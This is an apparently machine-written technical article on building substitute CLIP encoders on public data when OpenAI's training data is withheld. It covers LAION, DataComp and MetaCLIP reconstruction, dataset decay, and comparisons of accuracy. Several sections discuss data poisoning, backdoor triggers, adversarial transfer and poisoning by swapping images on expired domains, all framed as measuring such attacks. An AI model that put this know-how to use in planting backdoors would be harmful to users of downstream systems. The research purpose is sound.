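# Reproducing a CLIP-style image-text encoder when its training data is withheld, and what substitute training runs can show

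## What comes with a published CLIP encoder and what is withheld

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that turns text into vectors. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. OpenAI introduced the method in January 2021 and published trained networks, but withheld the 400 million image-text pairs it had trained them on. Other groups have since built networks on the same principle, and the term CLIP-style encoder covers any such pair of networks.

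Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *OpenVision* that multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, had relied almost exclusively on the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, from early open systems such as LLaVA to much newer ones. A weakness in the encoder could therefore reappear in many systems built on it. Researchers may want to know whether an outsider could have planted a weakness through the training data, or whether a particular photograph was in that data. Without the data, they need a stand-in for the original encoder, which they get from a substitute run, a training run on public data.

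### Training on matched pairs

For each training batch of N image-text pairs, the two networks compute N image vectors and N text vectors, all scaled to length one. The similarity of image i and text j, written sᵢⱼ, is the dot product of their vectors. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training raises the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking out, from 32,768 text snippets, the one that accompanied a given image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper on CLIP, gives the same number as the batch size for its training runs.

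The loss is the average of two terms, which is why it is called symmetric:

L = ½ [ L(image→text) + L(text→image) ]

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as answers, and the second treats each caption as a question with the N images as answers. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100.

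Take a batch of two pairs, with invented similarities and τ = 0.1:

| | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cat photo | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Dividing by τ turns the dog photo's row into 3 and 1. The correct caption's share is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and the penalty is −log 0.88 = 0.13. The cat photo's row becomes 2.5 and 4, which gives the correct caption a share of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.20. L(image→text) is the average of the two penalties, 0.16. The dog caption scores 3 with its own photo and 2.5 with the cat's, so its share is 0.62 and its penalty 0.47. The cat caption scores 4 with its own photo and 1 with the dog's, for a penalty of 0.05. L(text→image) is 0.26, and averaging the two directions gives a total loss of 0.21. More than half of that loss comes from the dog caption, because the cat photo's vector is too close to the caption's, and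 the next update moves the two apart. An encoder that gave every combination the same similarity would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on this batch and log 32,768, or about 10.4, on one of OpenAI's batches.

The loss on a pair depends on which other pairs are in the batch. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers this as the reason contrastive training benefits from long schedules, since a repeated pair is compared with different pairs each time. Two runs on identical data also give the networks different problems to solve if their batch sizes differ.

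### Zero-shot classification

A trained encoder can sort images into classes that nobody specified during training. The user writes a description of each class, typically in the form "A photo of a dog.", and the text network turns the descriptions into vectors. The image is assigned to the class whose vector is closest to the image's vector. This is one row of the table above, with class descriptions in place of captions. If a new photograph has a similarity of 0.27 with the dog description and 0.22 with the cat description, it is classified as a dog. The temperature changes the apparent confidence (0.62 at τ = 0.1, 0.99 at τ = 0.01) but not the ranking. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that this procedure classifies correctly.

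Zero-shot classification results depend on the list of classes the encoder is given. In one test, OpenAI gave the encoder a set of race labels together with terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and it put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under in the offensive classes. Adding the class "child" reduced the figure to about 8.7%, with the same weights and pictures. A different list could also change the number of attacks counted as successful by zero-shot classification, so anyone reporting that number has to report the class list as well.

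### What OpenAI disclosed

The January 2021 release consisted of the weights of two encoders, code to run them, and the paper. OpenAI released larger encoders later, the last in April 2022. The paper gives pseudocode for the loss and lists the main training settings. The published code loads the weights and computes vectors, but it does not include the training program. Li and colleagues say OpenAI never disclosed the data or the detailed training framework.

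Radford and colleagues outline how they collected CLIP's training data. They searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of about 500,000 queries, and kept at most about 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate rare ones. This produced 400 million pairs. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added frequent word pairs, titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and entries from the lexical database WordNet.

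If every query had reached the cap, the dataset would have held 10 billion pairs, 25 times its actual size. If each pair is counted under a single query, the average query supplied 800 pairs, and at most 20,000 queries, 4% of the list, can have reached the cap. The cap therefore limited the number of pairs for common subjects and did not affect rarer ones. The number of pairs each query supplied is unknown, as are the exact query list, the addresses of the images and the complete list of sources.

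In the *Model Card*, a short document that accompanies the weights, OpenAI wrote that the data came from a crawl of "a handful of websites" and from existing collections such as YFCC100M, a public set of Flickr media. It also wrote that it would not release the dataset and did not intend it as the basis for any commercial or deployed model.

OpenAI did identify a subset of about 15 million images from YFCC100M on which it had trained a smaller encoder for comparison. *OpenCLIP*, an open reimplementation of the training code, was used to train the same type of network on that subset. The result reached 32.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 classes, against 31.3% for OpenAI's run. OpenAI's undisclosed training code therefore probably contained nothing that greatly improves accuracy, at least at this scale. But 15 million pairs are less than 4% of the 400 million used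 to train the published CLIP encoders, and other systems don't use the smaller encoder in this comparison.

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images that also occurred in 35 test sets, and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap was 21.5% for Country211, because both it and part of the training data came from YFCC100M. The overlaps rarely changed measured accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Outsiders can rerun the test sets through the encoder, but they can't verify these findings because they don't have the training data to search for duplicates.

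### Later encoders on similar terms

Five years after CLIP, strong encoders are still released with public weights and private data. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced encoders of four sizes from Google DeepMind, trained on WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages. Unlike CLIP's loss, the SigLIP 2 loss treats every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two match. The paper describes the training recipe in detail, including the learning rate and the share of English pages, and anyone can download the weights, but Google has not released WebLI. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published with code in April 2026, also made its image-text encoders public but not their training data. They were trained on a filtered portion of WebLI with 116 million images, supplemented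 with captions written by other Google models.

Such encoders are also among the best available. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares vision encoders inside multimodal language models, and SigLIP 2 encoders take the first nine places. There are also encoders whose training data is public, and Li and colleagues built OpenVision to offer one that could match OpenAI's. A researcher who only needs a good encoder can choose an open one, but that does not help someone who wants to know about the encoder already inside a deployed system.

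### Experiments on weights and experiments on data

A researcher who has the weights can measure accuracy on any test set, compare any image with any text, and compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. An attacker can use these gradients to compute an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels, often too small to notice, that moves the image's vector towards a wrong description. If a perturbation computed on one encoder, called the surrogate encoder, also misleads a different encoder, the attack transfers. Attacking OpenAI's CLIP doesn't require a surrogate, since its own gradients are available. Transfer matters when the target's weights are withheld along with its training data, or when researchers want to know whether a perturbation found on a substitute works on the original.

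Other experiments must begin before training. In targeted poisoning, an attacker adds pairs to the training set so that the encoder later misclassifies one particular image as a class the attacker chose. A backdoor is a learned association that makes the encoder assign any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to a chosen class. Poisoned training pairs are one way to create a backdoor. To measure the effect of such pairs during pretraining, a researcher must train an encoder on data that includes them, and preferably another on data that doesn't. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the original 400 million pairs.

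The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. For a backdoor, each image with the trigger counts as an attempt, so a single training run yields a percentage because one encoder can classify thousands of such images. In targeted poisoning with one chosen image, a run yields only one success or failure, so measuring a rate requires either many chosen images or many trained encoders.

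Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Anyone can run such a test on OpenAI's encoder, but the results are hard to check because the training data is withheld. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) needed verifiable labels for *OpenLVLM-MIA*, a benchmark of 6,000 images, half of them members and half not. They therefore ruled out existing multimodal models that contain OpenAI's CLIP and built their own around an encoder trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Known data also lets researchers train shadow encoders, which they use to learn how members and non-members differ before trying the same test on another encoder.

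Tracing a behaviour to its source also requires the training data. The weights can show that an encoder places certain faces near certain words, but finding the captions responsible would mean searching the data for them, removing them and training again.

### Two kinds of substitute

A from-scratch substitute is an encoder that researchers train from random weights on public data. They know every image-text pair in the training set and can add, remove or alter pairs, but training takes a lot of computation. OpenAI trained its best encoder on 256 graphics processors for two weeks, and an experiment that needs twenty poisoned encoders would require twenty such runs. Smaller networks and datasets reduce the computation but make the substitute less like the original.

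A fine-tuned substitute starts from the original encoder's released weights, and researchers train it further on public data that contains the property under study, such as a backdoor. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, and the substitute begins with whatever the original learned from its private data, though further training may change it. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports such training on one of OpenAI's encoders, though to improve retrieval rather than to test security. The original encoder ranked the right caption first for 48.2% of images in the COCO collection. One pass over CC3M, a public set of about three million pairs, raised this to 52.2% with a method called ComCLIP and lowered it to 41.1% with another called CLIP-Refine. OpenAI trained on its 400 million pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion samples, so even a few thousandths of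 that training would be several times more than either method used.

Fine-tuning shows only what someone can do to a finished encoder, when the poisoned pairs come last and there is little other data to dilute their effect. Poisoned pairs in the original data would have been scattered among hundreds of millions of ordinary pairs from the first step, and later training might have strengthened their effect or gradually removed it.

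### How a from-scratch substitute can differ

Even a from-scratch substitute with the same architecture can depart from the original in data content, data size, training recipe and random seed.

The content of the training data is the hardest part to match because it is unknown. It matters for more than accuracy. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), whose sample includes nine encoders trained on OpenAI's data, links an encoder's biases to its training data. Encoders with similar scores can also behave differently. In the comparisons of Li and colleagues, an encoder trained on LAION-2B comes within 0.2 points of OpenAI's on ImageNet, but trails it by about ten points on questions about charts when each is built into the same language model and trained along with it. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of content because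 size and recipe also change. Large collections, such as the 194 public encoders in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), have the same problem, though statistical controls can reduce it there.

Data size matters when a substitute run is used to study poisoning. A hundred poisoned pairs are one in 30,000 in a dataset of three million, but one in four million in a dataset of 400 million. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs (the poison count), a small substitute gives roughly the right answer for the original. If it depends on their share of the data (the poison fraction), the attacker would need more than 13,000 pairs to have the same effect on the original, and the small run makes the attack look much easier than it is.

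The training recipe is everything that determines a run apart from data and seed: architecture, loss, batch size, learning rate, and number of samples seen. Bolya and colleagues changed the recipe step by step while holding a set of 2.3 billion pairs and the computing budget constant. Doubling the batch size, which also doubled the number of samples seen, added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 points on an average of six tests, ImageNet itself and five harder ones. A final stage at higher image resolution added 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. Since the harder tests gained more, two encoders with nearly equal ImageNet scores may still react quite differently to unusual images, which most attacks rely on. The recipe also determines how many times a poisoned pair is used in training. OpenAI's run used each pair 32 times, while a substitute that makes a single pass over a larger dataset would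 use it about once.

The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, which determines the captions each image is compared with in a batch. Only repeated runs with everything else fixed can reveal the seed's effect, and at full scale those are rarely affordable. Suppose a laboratory trains ten small encoders with different seeds and the same poisoned data, and the attack works in six. The estimated success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If the laboratory had trained only one encoder and the attack had worked, it could not have told whether the attack was reliable or had succeeded by chance.

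## Rebuilding the training set from public web data

Researchers training a substitute from scratch need image-text pairs they can inspect. They can take an existing caption collection, filter a web crawl with a trained CLIP model, or apply OpenAI's published selection rule to a crawl of their own. These datasets range from about three million to several billion pairs, compared with 400 million in OpenAI's.

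### Existing caption collections

Most public image-text data relies on alt-text, the text a web page supplies in case an image cannot be displayed. Screen readers also read it aloud, and search engines index it. Much of it describes the image badly or not at all.

The smallest collection in common use is Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, with about three million pairs. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), CC3M was built by gathering images and alt-text from the web and then cleaning them. Relaxing the cleaning rules produced its successor, CC12M, with 12 million pairs.

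YFCC100M holds about 99 million images and one million videos from Flickr, along with whatever text the users entered, which sometimes has little to do with the picture. OpenAI kept only the images with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million pairs, often called YFCC15M. It trained its smaller comparison encoder on these pairs. Since CLIP's data came partly from YFCC100M, a substitute trained on YFCC15M probably learns from some of the same images as the original.

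These collections have between 0.75% and 3.75% as many pairs as OpenAI's dataset. Security researchers use them because they are small enough to train on repeatedly. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports about 100 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for each attack tested on CC3M, and estimates about 400 hours on CC12M. Encoders trained on so little data are weak, and those from the CC3M runs have a zero-shot accuracy of about 17% on ImageNet.

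AI models have rewritten the captions in some versions of these collections, mainly for training image generators. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several of these versions in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. In PixelProse, which covers images from CC12M, the captions average about 90 words, and all of those examined open with a stock phrase such as "The image shows". An encoder trained on such captions learns from text quite unlike the web text OpenAI collected, so anyone describing a substitute run on CC12M has to say which captions it used.

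### Filtering a crawl with OpenAI's encoder

Most groups that want a dataset of OpenAI's size have turned to LAION, a non-profit organisation. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls LAION's datasets the most common replacement for the withheld data. LAION-400M has about as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's dataset. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions and make up LAION-2B.

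Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved since 2008. They extracted every image address that came with alt-text and used a program to detect the text's language. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links every 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion images take roughly four to six months, so even the original dataset contains images downloaded months apart.

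The group next dropped image files under 5 kilobytes and texts under five characters. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystifying CLIP Data* that this type of rule also removes the caption "dog". The group then ran each image and its text through ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP encoders, and computed the similarity of the two vectors. They discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of the encoder and a threshold of 0.26. This last step removed around 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

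An image-text pair can fall below a fixed similarity threshold even when zero-shot classification would match the two correctly. The dog photograph in the earlier example was classified correctly with a similarity of only 0.27 to "A photo of a dog.", but if that description had been its alt-text, the pair would have fallen below LAION's threshold.

### Why the filter is circular

The original encoder's scores thus determine which pairs its substitute can learn from. If the original never learned a rare animal's name, it gives a correctly captioned photograph of that animal a low score. The filter then removes the pair, and the substitute has fewer chances to learn the name. If the original overrates some pairs, perhaps because the caption's words are printed in the picture, those pairs stay in the training set. When the two encoders later share a strength or weakness, the filter may be part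 of the reason, so the similarity is not independent evidence about training on web data.

Xu and colleagues call this kind of filtering a form of distillation, as does *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The word is a little strong, because in ordinary distillation a new network learns to imitate a trained network's outputs. Here OpenAI's encoder only accepts or rejects each pair, and the new network trains on captions from the web. But a filter that rejects nine pairs in ten still strongly influences what remains.

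The circularity also affects poisoning experiments. A typical poisoned pair joins a picture of one thing to a caption about another. A clean CLIP encoder gives such a pair a low similarity score, so LAION's filter would tend to remove it. OpenAI's paper describes no comparable filter for the original data, so poisoned pairs planted on the web may have been more likely to enter OpenAI's training set than LAION's. Experimenters who add poisoned pairs to a finished dataset bypass the filter, so they don't measure this difference.

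The filter could also keep poisoned pairs. If the original encoder had already learned a backdoor, it would give high similarity scores to images with the trigger paired with captions naming the attacker's class. Finding the same backdoor in a substitute trained on LAION would then not show that it had arisen independently.

### DataComp and Data Filtering Networks

DataComp, a benchmark published in 2023, compares ways of filtering training data. It fixes the network, the training recipe and the tests, and participants compete by selecting image-text pairs from a common pool. The largest pool contains 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl, and a small one contains 12.8 million.

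In Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, the strongest standard filter for the small pool keeps the 30% of pairs that score highest under OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Keeping a fixed share sets the size of the dataset in advance, whereas with LAION's threshold the size depends on the scores. Both methods are circular because they use an OpenAI encoder to select the data for reproducing one. Xu and colleagues add that the organisers' billion-pair selection, DataComp-1B, also favours images close to ImageNet's training images, which makes ImageNet accuracy a less neutral test of an encoder trained on that selection.

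The image-text pairs that score highest under OpenAI's encoder are not necessarily the most useful for training. Kang and colleagues let a coding agent propose rules for selecting data from the small pool, train on the selected data and revise the rules. The agent found selections that clearly beat the top-30% filter on the average of DataComp's tests. Because the pool is unfiltered, researchers can also use it to build a substitute training set that does not depend on OpenAI's scores.

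Data Filtering Networks (DFN), another proposal from 2023, replaces OpenAI's encoder with a network trained specifically for filtering. According to Chuang and colleagues, its developers trained that network on high-quality private data. A DFN dataset therefore does not rely on the original encoder, but it does depend on another dataset that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's selection rule

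Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to avoid model-based filters. Their method, MetaCLIP, turns OpenAI's brief description of its queries and its cap of 20,000 pairs per query into a program that selects image-text pairs using only their text.

They began by rebuilding the query list, whose items they call entries. OpenAI had named the ingredients but not the list:

| Ingredient | Entries | Threshold |
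|---|---|---|
| Words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | at least 100 occurrences, as OpenAI stated |
| Word pairs in English Wikipedia | 100,646 | estimated |
| WordNet concepts | 86,654 | all, as OpenAI stated |
| Wikipedia article titles | 61,235 | estimated |

Xu and colleagues chose the total of exactly 500,000. They set the threshold for word pairs so that about 100,000 would qualify, and filled the remaining places with article titles.

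The program then searches each English caption for entries, as plain strings of characters, and discards captions that contain none, which removes about half. Running it on 15 snapshots of Common Crawl produced a pool of 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, or 3.5 per caption. About 16,000 entries, 3.2% of the list, have more than 20,000 matches each and account for 94.5% of all matches. "Of" alone has 120 million and "photo" has 54 million, while 114,000 entries have none.

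The cap comes next. If an entry e has nₑ matches in the pool and the cap is t = 20,000, the program gives that entry the probability

pₑ = min(1, t/nₑ)

It goes through the entries that a caption matches and makes a random draw for each, with probability pₑ of success. One success is enough to keep the pair. A caption's chance of staying is therefore

P(keep) = 1 − Πₑ (1 − pₑ)

with the product running over all entries in the caption. Take one entry with 1,000,000 matches, which gets a probability of 20,000/1,000,000 = 0.02, and another with 5,000, which is under the cap and gets a probability of 1. A further entry with 200,000 matches gets 0.1.

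| Entries in the caption | Chance that the pair stays |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 matches | 2% |
| 5,000 matches | 100% |
| 1,000,000 and 5,000 matches | 100% |
| 1,000,000 and 200,000 matches | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% |

The algorithm therefore keeps every caption that contains a rare entry, whatever else the caption says, so a common word can appear in more captions than the cap. If all million captions with the common entry contained nothing else on the list, about 20,000 would remain. If 5,000 of them also contained the rare entry, all 5,000 would stay, along with 2% of the other 995,000, for a total of about 24,900. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain in their dataset, but under their own algorithm that is roughly the number admitted by the draws for "photo", and captions that contain both "photo" and a rare entry add to it.

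OpenAI's description, "up to 20,000" pairs per query, fits both this procedure and a stricter one that stops counting once 20,000 captions contain the word. The two would produce different datasets, and the difference also matters for poisoning. If someone had planted 100 pairs whose captions matched only the million-match entry, MetaCLIP's rule would keep two of them on average. The number of poisoned pairs on the web can therefore differ greatly from the number in the training set, and attack experiments usually control only the latter.

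With t = 20,000, the pool shrinks from 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million, the size OpenAI reported. The procedure also improves the match between images and texts, although it doesn't use the images. Human raters scored how well the text fitted the image, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 pairs from before the capping step and 100 from after it. The average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.41.

Because their selection uses only text, Xu and colleagues can choose pairs before downloading any images, whereas LAION had to download an image before its filter could score it. They download only the pairs they keep, about a tenth of the English pairs in their larger collection. This let them process every Common Crawl snapshot from 2013 to April 2023. From that larger pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs, they made a dataset of one billion pairs with the cap at 20,000 and one of 2.5 billion with the cap at 170,000.

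### What the reconstruction has to guess

The estimated thresholds are probably the smallest guesses in the query list. OpenAI chose article titles by search volume. Xu and colleagues found no data on search volume, so they used page views from 26 random days between April 2018 and September 2022. Because that period runs well past CLIP's release, some titles on their list may refer to events that happened after OpenAI made its list.

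Less is known about where the pairs came from. OpenAI said it crawled a handful of websites and used existing collections, whereas Common Crawl covers the web broadly. The 15 snapshots used for the 400-million-pair dataset run from January 2021, the month CLIP was released, to January 2023. Almost all of the crawling therefore happened after OpenAI had finished collecting, although many of the pages would have been older.

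One experiment suggests that the source of the pairs matters a good deal. Xu and colleagues used the same selection rule to draw a billion pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, but encoders trained on them were no better overall than encoders trained on 400 million pairs from the team's own pool. They suspect that DataComp's program for reading web pages acted as a hidden filter, because it collected only image addresses beginning with "http" and so missed the shortened addresses that many well-made sites use for their own pictures. If such a detail can change the value of a pool, knowing OpenAI's selection rule but not its sources leaves much about its training data uncertain.

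Xu and colleagues also removed duplicates, used an internal Meta system to discard images in 96 categories of harmful content, and blurred faces before training. The blurring makes their encoders a poor substitute for the original in any experiment about recognising people.

Accuracy does not show whether a guess about the original training set is right. ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points with caps of 15,000, 20,000 and 35,000, about the variation between random seeds. An encoder trained on a reconstruction can also score higher than the original encoder, as MetaCLIP's do on ImageNet, even when the two training sets contain quite different pairs.

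The sampling program also selects a partly different set of pairs each time it runs. Three runs on the 1.6-billion-pair pool produced datasets of nearly the same size, with a standard deviation of 4,035 pairs. But a caption with a 2% chance of being chosen in one run has the same 2% chance in the next, so two runs share few of the pairs whose captions match only common words. Xu and colleagues published their code and the number of matches for each entry, but anyone who wants to inspect or change the training pairs has to run the code on their own crawl.

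### MetaCLIP 2 and other languages

Chuang and colleagues extended the method to more than 300 languages in 2025. Their program identifies a caption's language, then searches the caption for entries from that language's list, because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" is a preposition in German, but in English it can refer to the American university MIT.

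A single cap would not work for all languages, because 20,000 matches is modest for English but enormous for a language with little web text. Chuang and colleagues instead hold the share of matches that belong to uncapped entries at about 6% in every language. For example, if a language had four entries with 2, 4, 14 and 80 matches, the two rarest would have 6% of the 100 matches, so the program would set the cap at 4. It would keep every caption that matches either of the rare entries and give the other two entries sampling probabilities of 4/14 (29%) and 4/80 (5%).

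The 6% figure comes from the reconstructed English dataset. Chuang and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI's data as well, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

The multilingual dataset differs from the data behind OpenAI's CLIP, which was built from an English query list. It is more relevant to multilingual encoders such as SigLIP 2, whose training data, WebLI, Google withholds. But it is still only a loose match, because WebLI is derived from Google Image Search, according to Chuang and colleagues. The training recipe also has to change. English makes up about 44% of the pairs, so Chuang and colleagues increased the batch size and the total number of samples by a factor of 2.3 to give the encoder as much English as before.

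### Public datasets that shrink and change

A researcher who downloads CC3M, LAION or DataComp gets a list of web addresses and captions and has to fetch the images separately. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the owner of an address can take the image down or replace it. The same list can therefore produce different datasets at different times.

Two downloads of CC3M give an idea of the loss. In March 2023, researchers fetched 2,783,547 of the dataset's roughly three million training images for a revised version of *DialogCC* (2022), a collection of dialogues with pictures. Huang and colleagues (2025) could obtain only 2.3 million pairs, 17% fewer than the 2023 download.

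LAION-5B is much newer but has also lost images. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the dataset's links were dead.

The missing images are a slightly biased sample. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compares 1,000 DataComp images that failed to download with 1,000 that succeeded. The failed ones were larger on average, contained more faces and had higher CLIP similarity scores, though the differences were small. If images kept disappearing in this pattern, the dataset would gradually lose some of its better-matched image-text pairs.

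Some broken links still return an image, so a download program counts them as successes. Huang and colleagues found images in CC3M that show only a notice that the picture is unavailable, still paired with the captions of the lost photographs. The new owner of a lapsed domain could also deliberately substitute a different picture, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes as a way to poison training data.

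Link decay makes it harder to know what an encoder was trained on, which is one of the main reasons for using public data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* makes this point about Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-5B. An address on the LAION-5B list may have been dead or led to a different picture when the developers downloaded the images, so the list cannot prove that a given image was in the training data. To prove what a substitute encoder was trained on, researchers need a stored copy of the images used in the run, or at least a record of them.

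### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) took all its datasets offline the same day, describing the step as temporary. It also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports checking the dataset against lists of known material from child protection organisations. The lists contained hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or web address, so LAION could find matches without opening any image. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 in the Stanford report, and believes many were already dead.

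The released versions leave out far more than that. The "research" version drops about 65 million pairs that a classifier rated very likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version drops about 176 million, using a lower threshold to exclude most sexual content. LAION's safety classifiers take CLIP vectors as input, so the original encoder influenced this round of filtering too.

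LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion in the original release. Neither of the stated removals accounts for the gap. Re-LAION contains no new links, and researchers must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it.

Encoders trained on LAION-2B before the withdrawal remain in use, but a group that wants to retrain one from scratch can no longer get the original list from LAION. It can use Re-LAION's English subset instead, but it will lack any images that have since disappeared from the web. Groups that kept an old download can delete everything in it that is missing from Re-LAION, as LAION recommends.

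### Repeating a substitute run

These losses matter little within a single laboratory if it stores the images and trains both the clean and the poisoned encoder on the same copy, because any missing pairs are missing from both. They become a problem when another laboratory tries to repeat the experiment from the published list.

Suppose an experiment trained on three million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, for a poison fraction of 0.01%. A second laboratory that can obtain only 2.3 million pairs must choose between keeping 300 poisoned pairs, which raises the fraction to 0.013%, and keeping the fraction, which lowers the count to 230. If the original run made 30 passes over its data, the laboratory must also choose between keeping 30 passes and keeping the total of 90 million samples, which takes 39 passes and so shows the encoder each poisoned pair 39 times instead of 30. If the two experiments'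 results differ, the cause might be the lost pairs, the poison fraction, the extra repetitions or the random seed.

Large effects can survive such changes. With their 2.3 million CC3M pairs, Huang and colleagues reproduced the attack results of an earlier study by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, but not its accuracy on clean images. They attributed the difference in accuracy to the missing data. Many of the attacks they tested succeed on nearly every image, so the data could change somewhat without hiding the effect. A finding that depends on a difference of a few percentage points, or on a few particular captions, would be harder to reproduce.

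Hashes of the training images help with part of the problem. LAION computed them for LAION-5B in early 2023, after research on poisoning through changed links. Anyone who downloads the images now can reject files that no longer match, so replaced images are recorded as missing instead of entering the training set unnoticed. Two laboratories can also compare hashes and train on the pairs they both still have.

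A dataset that includes the images would avoid the decay. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* proposes using Creative Commons images, which others may store and redistribute, and introduces a collection called CommonCatalog. Such images rarely come with usable captions, so a captioning model, BLIP-2, generated the ones in CommonCatalog. A substitute encoder trained on this dataset would be easier to reproduce, but its training text would be less like what people write on the web.

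## How retrained encoders compare with the original

An encoder trained on public data can differ from OpenAI's because of the data or the training code, and researchers cannot tell which from one accuracy figure. They can test the code by running it on data that OpenAI also trained on. If the results match OpenAI's, they can then change the data and attribute most of any difference to that change.

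### Testing the code on shared data

A model trained with the *OpenCLIP* code scored 1.4 points higher on ImageNet than OpenAI's own model trained on the same 15 million YFCC100M pairs. Both used ResNet-50, an older type of image network built from convolutions. The OpenCLIP run used no outside data and no larger model, so the difference comes from the code, the settings, the random seed or images that had disappeared from Flickr.

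In a slide presentation, the *OpenCLIP* developers credit "lots of guidance" from Jong Wook Kim and Alec Radford, two of CLIP's creators, so the code is not an independent reconstruction from the published paper. Their guidance makes it more likely that the code follows OpenAI's closely, but the match doesn't show that the paper alone contains enough detail to reproduce CLIP.

The *OpenCLIP* documentation also reports a run on Conceptual Captions, where a larger ResNet reached 22.2%. It gives no OpenAI result for that dataset, so the figure is useful mainly for checking one's own installation.

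Matching the original on 15 million pairs does not show how larger runs will behave. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used the same code to train much larger networks. About halfway through training, the loss suddenly jumped or became undefined, a problem that a small ResNet trained on YFCC would not have revealed. Lower learning rates and architecture changes did not help, but storing numbers in a format with a wider range solved the problem.

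Some evidence suggests that the code also works properly at the larger scale. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) reports a separate reproduction of CLIP on LAION-400M that scored slightly higher than OpenCLIP's encoder trained on the same data, but lower than OpenAI's. Since two groups using different code both fell short of OpenAI's encoder, a mistake in one of the programs is unlikely to explain the gap.

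### OpenAI's data against LAION

Cherti and colleagues made the main comparison at full scale by training 29 encoders on LAION data. They varied the network size, the number of image-text pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion) and the number of samples seen (3, 13 or 34 billion). The runs took more than a million hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

Most of the networks have counterparts among OpenAI's. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. The letter gives the size of the network (B for base, L for large), and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches require more computation because there are more of them. ViT-H/14 is larger than any vision transformer OpenAI released as part of CLIP.

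| Encoder | Pairs | Samples seen | ImageNet | VTAB+ | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 13 billion | 75.5 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 75.2 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| LAION-2B ViT-H/14 | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 78.0 | 56.4 | 73.4 |

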